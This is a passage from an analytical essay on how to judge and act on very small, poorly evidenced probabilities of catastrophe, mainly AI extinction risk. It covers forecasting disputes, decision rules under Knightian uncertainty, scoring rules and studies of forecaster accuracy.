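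Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents this kind of research as a mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the pub's brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, or one in a quadrillion for both. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. He puts the chance of that at 99%, which reduces the expected benefit of buying the pint to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days.

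The stranger then warns Pascal that all his other choices raise the same problem as the mugging. Driving to one shop rather than another slightly changes the chance of hitting a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally far-fetched story about the other shop and hopes that the two cancel. But he has no reason to think they cancel exactly, so if he maximises expected value, he has to choose where to shop by how it affects the chance of human extinction.

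Leaving out future generations does not fully protect Pascal. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 8.3 billion people is worth about $83, which is more than a pint costs. But leaving them out limits what the stranger can demand, because he can't threaten more people than exist. If Pascal lowers his probability to one in a quintillion, the chance is worth about 8 cents and he can refuse to buy the pint. When future people count, the stranger can answer every reduction in the probability by describing a larger future.

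Thornley distinguishes the level of a risk from a change in it. One person may be unable to change even a large risk, so the objection that a person's effect is tiny is separate from the objection that the risk is tiny. Using figures from longtermists, Kosonen calculated that a $4,000 donation has a 1-in-125-trillion chance of preventing extinction by a pandemic in the next century. Counting only people alive today, that is about $60 million per expected life saved, so the donation would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test even without a rule about small probabilities. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, the same donation saves an expected 80 lives. The objection about tiny personal effects therefore succeeds against appeals to individual donors that need the far future to make up for a negligible effect.

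It is less clear what the complaint implies for someone choosing a career. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guesses that almost anyone who works on AI safety lowers existential risk by at most about 50 in a million. He considers that too small a chance to devote a life to, though he would accept long odds for something that takes as little effort as voting. Another commenter replies that few people would call a lottery with those odds (1 in 20,000) Pascalian if it paid out more than it took in. The complaint is weak when applied to governments, because they can fund a whole programme and change laws.

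Some critics object that the evidence is thin, and they may not think the probability is small. They oppose basing laws or career changes on beliefs that have no connection to a record of past events. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an asteroid impact can be a sound basis for action if astronomers have calculated it from long observation, while a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe may not be. Replying that 5% is far from tiny does not answer their objection. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using AI catastrophe probabilities in policy on these grounds.

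Thin evidence is also the best reason to refuse Balfour's stranger, since Pascal made up both of his probabilities on the spot and either could be wrong by a factor of a million. Among serious arguments, thin evidence most weakens those that depend on a particular figure, such as Jones's recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP. It is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley's case for spending up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance, which needs only about a 1-in-65,000 chance of success. It weakens reassuring forecasts equally, so a critic who thinks the evidence is too thin to support an estimate of 5% cannot use it to support one of 0.01%.

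## The view that the probabilities cannot guide policy, and the rules proposed instead

The most detailed version of the complaint about thin evidence comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a probability cannot provide that justification unless someone can explain where it came from. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would disadvantage the people and companies that use open models in order to guard against a danger that many reasonable people doubt.

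### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from an accepted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk by counting past cases. Their estimates may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they include, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Forecasters have tried to estimate AI risk the same way, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. Laplace's rule gave estimates that differed by a factor of nearly 2,000 for the same record of human survival, which supports critics' objection to these estimates.

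Calculating a probability from theory requires a model like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

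The only remaining basis for the probabilities is judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models of what would happen after someone built powerful AI, only speculation that anyone might offer.

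Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, normally a guide to whose judgement to trust, cannot show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, a common formula for grading forecasts, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better. Under the Brier rule, another common formula, it would take about a trillion.

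The numbers are this large mainly because only one question in a hundred in the test concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, and because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concerned such unlikely events, roughly a thousand would be enough. People could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers in a field with many of them, such as flood insurance. But they could not show that skill with floods carries over to AI, so the argument about track records depends on the lack of similar cases.

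Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to circles that worry about extinction. If forecasters always favoured the incumbent, a few elections would reveal their bias, but nothing similar corrects a shared bias about AI. The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the upper end.

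The argument about penalties is weaker than the one about shared bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That average is also the fair price for a bet on the event and the right probability to use when calculating an expected loss, even though it is about fifty times the lower figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They leave these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. A commenter on the essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks developers should have to show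 that their systems are safe could accept everything in the essay about unreliable forecasts and still favour restrictions.

Figures can also mislead the officials who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. Words can be at least as misleading. At a June 2026 panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Because Khan gave a number, others could at least see that she meant something different by optimism.

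### Whether a decision implies a probability

The blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which he wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. If experts say only that people are "unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, a space agency cannot tell whether they mean 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each.

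Alexander also denies that giving a probability implies more knowledge than a person has. A person should give 50% to heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Others can ask how much evidence lies behind the figure. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than those about politics, but he thinks they know enough to do better than a guess made with no information. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, and AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention.

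Alexander goes further in an older passage, arguing that people who make a decision have already judged a probability. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani quotes the passage in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. In Alexander's example, NASA tells the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits but would still put the army on alert, and not banana plantations. According to Alexander, this shows that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

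Masrani replies that people do not decide this way. The president would think of several actions, look for objections to each, ask advisers for more objections, and choose the action with the best answers to them. Masrani adds that people can learn from an argument but not from an invented number. For example, if Toby Ord reports roughly a one-in-two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within a century, anyone can answer with 0.00001% and also claim to be an expert.

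An outsider can draw conclusions from what people do, though Masrani may be right about how they think. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss. A government that wants the best result on average should adopt the rule if the chance of the loss is above 1% and reject it if the chance is lower. Either way, it acts as if it knew whether the chance was above 1%. Leaving AI development unrestricted is also such a decision, so a government cannot avoid the problem by declining to name a figure.

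Even so, an observer can infer very little about the probability from the decision, since 2% and 60% would both justify the rule. A government that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome might adopt it without any view of the odds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that probabilities inferred from choices can be untrustworthy. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from how his two Labradors avoid cars and strangers, but this would not show that the dogs had any basis for estimating the danger.

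Alexander's defence therefore succeeds against anyone who says that one-off events cannot have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about that, but they object that nobody can tell a good estimate of AI risk from a bad one. In Alexander's best example, an oil trader would do well to use forecasts from Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, on whether Congress will impeach a president. The trader can trust those forecasts because many of the team's earlier ones have proved accurate. No forecaster has such a record on extinction, so the example does not answer the objection.

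### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Sunstein suggests that AI may be such a case, and asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. But Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving out catastrophes of unknown probability, including runaway AI, could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis.

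Decision theorists have proposed several rules for these situations. The table applies them to four possible AI policies, with invented gains and losses in trillions of dollars. Even a pause leads to a loss if AI is dangerous, because developers in other countries may carry on.

| Policy | If AI is controllable | If AI is dangerous | Largest regret | Average of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
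| No new rules | +100 | −100 | 90 | 0 |
| Tests before release | +80 | −50 | 40 | +15 |
| Licences for large models | +45 | −20 | 55 | +12.5 |
| Pause in development | 0 | −10 | 100 | −5 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. A pause loses 10 at worst, which is less than any other policy could lose, so it is the maximin choice. That would be true even if having no new rules were worth 100,000 when AI proved controllable, because maximin depends only on the worst cases.

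Minimax regret does take account of missed gains. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any policy could have achieved there. If AI is controllable, tests before release bring 80 when 100 was possible, a regret of 20. If AI is dangerous, they lead to a loss of 50 when a pause would have limited the loss to 10, a regret of 40. The largest regret for tests is therefore 40, and every other policy has a larger maximum, so tests are the choice under this rule.

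Oddly, the choice under this rule can depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose parliament refuses to consider having no new rules. The best result available if AI is controllable then falls from 100 to 80, and the largest regret for licences falls from 55 to 35. Tests still have a largest regret of 40, so the rule now selects licences, although the results of tests and licences have not changed.

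People can also look for a policy that has acceptable results in every scenario. A country might insist on gaining at least 20 if AI is controllable and losing no more than 30 if it is dangerous. Only licences meet both conditions. If the country could bear a loss of 50, tests would also be acceptable, so the choice depends heavily on the limits people set.

Someone who treats the two scenarios as equally likely would choose tests, which have the highest average. Alexander uses the same principle when he gives 50% to a question a person knows nothing about. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think them equal. The result also depends on how people divide the possibilities. If they split the dangerous scenario into misuse and loss of control, with the same losses in each, they give danger two thirds of the weight instead of half, and licences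 have the highest average. An optimist who looks only at the best case would choose no new rules, so each of the four policies is best under at least one decision rule.

The possible gains and losses in the table are of similar size, but people who worry about AI catastrophe think the losses could be far larger. If every loss were 20 times as large, a pause would be the best choice under minimax regret, as it already is under maximin, and no policy would meet the country's limits. The policy with the highest expected value would be no new rules if the chance that AI is dangerous were below about 2%, tests from there to 5.5%, licences up to about 18%, and a pause above that. The main surveys' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 run from about 2% to 12%, so the best policy on average would depend on a probability that forecasters dispute.

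### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example that makes maximin look sensible. With option A, a person either receives $100 or is shot. With option B, the person either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice made the maximin rule famous, described three conditions under which it makes sense: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to results they can hardly accept. Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

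AI may well meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable results, but it is much less likely to meet the one about gains. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also lose society extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. In the table, moving from licences to a pause gives up 45 if AI is controllable and saves 10 if it is dangerous, so the case for maximin is weak. If the losses were 20 times as large, the move would still give up 45 if AI is controllable but would save 200 if it is dangerous, making the case much stronger.

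Many economists object that only people with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes known probabilities, which people facing Knightian uncertainty do not have. He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. In some of these cases they do not need maximin. For example, they should adopt a rule that costs $100 million if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This break-even reasoning works better for Shulman and Thornley's small AI safety budget than for spending on the scale Jones recommends, because published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of Jones's break-even point.

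A society that always followed maximin could also ruin itself. Sunstein imagines one that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with lesser dangers that have up to a 90% chance of happening. Paying to prevent even one of the catastrophes might leave it with no money to deal with the lesser dangers.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concluded that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce wellbeing. He also pointed out that a new technology may offer "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits. His 2024 essay still advises caution about giving up such benefits, but it defends strong protective measures when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. AI is one of its examples. He admits that two examples used by earlier defenders of maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look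 badly out of date.

### Precaution and preparation

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people should avoid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), accepts that the principle can work as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected dangers. But every course of action carries some risk, so people who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing. All four policies in the table could lead to a loss, including the pause, which would also delay any medicines that AI might help to discover.

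A usable precautionary rule has to limit which dangers count. Gardiner considers only realistic threats, but people cannot tell realistic threats from far-fetched ones without judging, at least roughly, how likely each is. The rule therefore still relies on the probabilities that precaution was meant to replace, though only as a threshold. Applying a threshold requires less precision than making a forecast, because people can agree that a danger is realistic without agreeing on whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

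Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who questioned their confidence asks them to check that these policies would also do enough good if the risk were high. Tests before release, for example, may catch enough ordinary faults to justify their expense if AI is controllable, but in the table they still leave a loss of 50 if AI is dangerous.

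Disaster planners try to limit the damage when prevention fails. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, calls this "fail safer". At the panel described by Harvard Kennedy School, she said planners should judge themselves by whether a disaster kills 100,000 people or 4,000. Her standard suits cyberattacks, power grid failures and most AI accidents. It is much less useful for extinction or a permanent loss of control, because people could not recover.

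*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) recommends using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the RAND researchers think governments should treat rapid AI progress the same way. Governments would agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Language models wrote most of the paper's draft, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.

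Part of their reason is that a bare probability is of little use to an official. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular action would change that chance, so they want forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies. A second commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can do this well for AI. The commenter argues that astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but that AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The RAND approach doesn't need one exact figure, but planners can't prepare for everything, so they still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to spend money on.

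### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, disagrees with Tetlock about whether people can reduce such dangers by estimating probabilities better. In 2022 Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tournaments reward people for being right about fairly ordinary events, but when a danger has a fat tail, one extreme event can matter more than all the others together, as in Weitzman's argument about climate change. Taleb and his co-authors prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest events.

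In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) fairly restate the objection that a 10% gain in forecasters' accuracy about small changes in next year's global temperature would be worthless if they missed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump. They answer that the tournaments were never meant to measure such chances. American intelligence agencies wanted better forecasts on questions whose answers would soon be known, and the organisers chose events that specialists thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information.

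Tetlock and colleagues use signal detection theory to show how the two approaches could fit together. The theory distinguishes between a forecaster's skill at telling real threats from harmless ones and the choice of how readily to sound the alarm. Better forecasters make fewer mistakes at any given level of caution. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves that roughly match the tournament results. On these curves, superforecasters who catch 50% of real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share. Someone as cautious as Taleb might want to catch 99% of threats, and then even superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 90% of harmless cases.

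A false-alarm rate of 16% is a much bigger problem when real threats are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible threats (1%) are real. The superforecasters sound the alarm for five of the 10 real threats and for 16% of the other 990, which is about 158. Only five of their 163 alarms, or about 3%, are right, compared with 1.6% of the ordinary forecasters' alarms. If half of the 1,000 threats were real, which is closer to tournament conditions, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms would be right, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecasters'.

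Alarms can be useful even if only 3% of them are correct. In this example, the chance that a threat is real is 3% if the superforecasters sound the alarm and 0.6% if they do not. If responding always prevents the harm, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as the harm would cost more than about 33 times as much as the response. An inspection or an extra round of safety tests could easily be cheap enough, but shutting down an industry 163 times to stop five threats would be much harder to justify.

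The calculation also favors superforecasters by assuming that they are as skilled with rare threats as with events that have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested how rare events must be before that happens, and they admit it might take centuries to learn who judges the rarest events well.

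Taleb and his co-authors also concede that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they limit their precautions to systemic risks from a precise class of fat-tailed processes. Tetlock and colleagues argue that this reintroduces probability, because someone has to decide which claims are frivolous. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

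Tetlock's side has the stronger argument on this last point, because extreme value theory offers little help in deciding whether an unprecedented story about AI is frivolous. The theory can help when people have many smaller events to learn from, as they do with floods and asteroids. Taleb's side has the stronger argument about tournaments, since a good record on questions with a 10% to 90% chance is weak evidence of skill at telling 1% from 0.01%. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates to the experts' higher ones in the dispute about AI.

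### Acting early or late

Governments also have to decide how long to wait for better evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many co-authors, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin notes in its summary of the report that acting on limited evidence could also inhibit innovation. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. The report does not recommend particular policies.

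Waiting for better evidence before imposing safety rules saves money but risks an accident in the meantime. Suppose the rules cost $20 billion a year and would prevent a $1 trillion accident. A government that waits two years saves $40 billion. If it could repeal the rules later at no cost, waiting makes sense on average only when the chance of the accident during those two years is below 4%. Waiting is more attractive if the rules would be hard to repeal, and less attractive if the harm would be irreversible.

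Sunstein points out that American guidance on regulation, in force until 2023, allowed agencies to postpone a decision until they had more data but warned that delay has costs. An agency that lacks the data to estimate a risk will usually also lack the data to estimate the cost of waiting. Sunstein expects research to make some unknown probabilities known over time, which is a good reason to wait only if the danger is distant enough for the research to come first.

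Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if early warning signs had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if the analysts had had a proven record. At 10%, a pandemic would still have been unlikely, but stockpiling masks and expanding laboratories would have been cheap compared with the pandemic that followed.

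The warning signs that Sarma and colleagues propose for AI would let governments prepare now and save the most expensive measures until the evidence is stronger. This works only if the signs appear long enough before the harm. The RAND team notes that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, and that if they are right, much of the preparation may come too late.

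## Whether anyone can be shown to judge rare events well

Even planners who don't need an exact probability for a danger need forecasters who can tell a small probability from a far smaller one. A public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament gives reason to doubt that most people can, because the answers depended heavily on how the organisers asked the questions.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers asked 912 college graduates to state probabilities as percentages. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample first saw ten examples of odds, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. They then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance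 of each risk. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate for AI had fallen 600,000-fold. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 280. The order of the dangers also changes, with human extinction 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death from lightning in the percentage answers but 50 times less likely in the odds answers.

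The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Percentages may push answers up, because people like whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Examples of very rare events may pull answers down towards the probabilities of those events. Researchers could separate the effects by asking two groups for percentages and two for odds, and showing the examples to only one group in each pair.

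There are other reasons to think format matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it advises against asking readers to compare "1 in X" figures, because some people take a larger X to mean a larger risk. A respondent who made that mistake could have entered a large X when they meant that the risk was high.

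Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with AI experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters were also willing to go far below 1%, giving a median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. If a change of wording lowered the AI experts' answers only a hundredfold, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

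### How many questions a test would take

People normally find out who judges probabilities well by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose some kind of accident has a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. Compared with someone who says 1%, this forecaster loses on average, per question,

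Brier rule: (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Logarithmic rule: 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

Under the Brier rule, saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty, even though the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. In a tournament that mixes elections with rare disasters, people's Brier scores will therefore depend almost entirely on how well they forecast the elections.

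The logarithmic penalty, added up over many independent questions, gives the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one forecaster over the other. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3, and the expected evidence against the mistaken forecaster reaches that level after about 210 questions. The table shows possible results of a test of that length.

| Accidents in 210 questions | Chance of this result | What the outcomes favour |
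|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | The forecast of 0.1%, by 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 26% | The forecast of 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | The forecast of 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 35% | The forecast of 1%, by more than 150 to 1 |

Only about a third of such tests would produce evidence of 20 to 1. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If one accident happens, the better forecaster wins under the logarithmic rule but loses under the Brier rule, so the worse forecaster would win 38% of these tests under the Brier rule and 12% under the logarithmic rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

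Testing forecasts of rarer events takes more questions. Telling a correct forecast of 0.1% from a mistaken one of 0.01% takes about 2,100 questions on average, and the number grows tenfold each time both probabilities are ten times smaller. Seismologists can sometimes get that many, because they can divide a region into thousands of small areas and forecast each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines how often different scores could separate two forecasts when the true probability is 0.1%, with between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It recommends checking whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts before looking at any outcomes.

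Forecasts of human extinction fail that check because survival is the only outcome anyone could score. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. The outcomes of 210 separate questions about AI disasters in different countries and years would share causes, so they would provide far less evidence than 210 unrelated accidents.

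### Scores for the worst outcomes

Some dangers vary in size, and forecasters can give a probability for each size, as weather services do for rainfall. But a long record of forecasting ordinary rain is little evidence of skill at forecasting extreme floods. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. For any such rule, statisticians can construct a forecast that is badly wrong about the extremes but scores almost as well as the correct one. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) questions whether these rules are adequate for judging forecasts of extremes. A forecaster who gives accurate probabilities for AI accidents that kill fewer than a million people could therefore have an excellent score even if their probability for accidents that kill a billion is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

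Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose 1,000 possible disasters each have a 1% chance, and ten of them happen. One forecaster gave 1% to all of them and another gave 50%. On the ten that happened, the second forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.25 against 0.98, where lower is better). On all 1,000, the first forecaster does better, averaging 0.01 against 0.25.

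*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the most skilful forecasters are bound to look bad when people judge them only on extreme outcomes, and that forecasters who expect this have a reason to overstate the extremes. Someone who predicted a major AI cyberattack for 2026 deserves some credit after the events of July, but that credit should be weighed against the attacks they predicted that never happened. It is just as easy to give too much credit to a forecaster who dismisses rare dangers. Across twenty independent 1% dangers, there is an 82% chance that none occurs, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time will have a perfect record.

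### The accuracy study of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public, tested for comparison, did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

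Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The institute found this by comparing the groups' average probabilities with the results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
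| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent tests. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1, but only if the tests were independent. The lower figure is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better in 2022, but it is far from conclusive.

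Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, as one would expect if neither group's tendency is right in every field.

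Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change will do well on such questions until something big happens, so its success is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

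In the study, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risks, including extinction, although the more accurate members of the public tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Readers therefore can't use the scores to decide whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure.

Skill may still matter in forecasting catastrophes. The two camps may have agreed too much about the short run for its outcomes to show which was more accurate. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, an article written with the institute about the tournament, notes that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so learning the correct answers could not reveal who was right about 2100.

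The results on AI progress are relevant to only part of a catastrophe forecast. The superforecasters were wrong about the speed of progress, so they have a good reason to revise their timing. But most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts remained when both assumed the same technology, and benchmark scores can't show which group is right about the remaining disagreement.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. People could therefore learn much more from a single surprise than from a single year without one.

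### Records over decades

Skill at short-range forecasting is well established. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu analysed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describe skill as a stable trait, since people who have been highly accurate tend to remain so. Much less is known about forecasts over ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasting exercises and found that predictions were often too vague to judge, and that the information needed to check precise ones could be hard to find.

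*Long range subjective probability* (2016) provides one of the few tests of whether people can judge rare events well, using forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about slow changes that seldom happen in any given year. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where expertise gave no advantage. This is some evidence that expert knowledge can help with predicting uncommon events, even decades ahead, if the experts understand their causes well.

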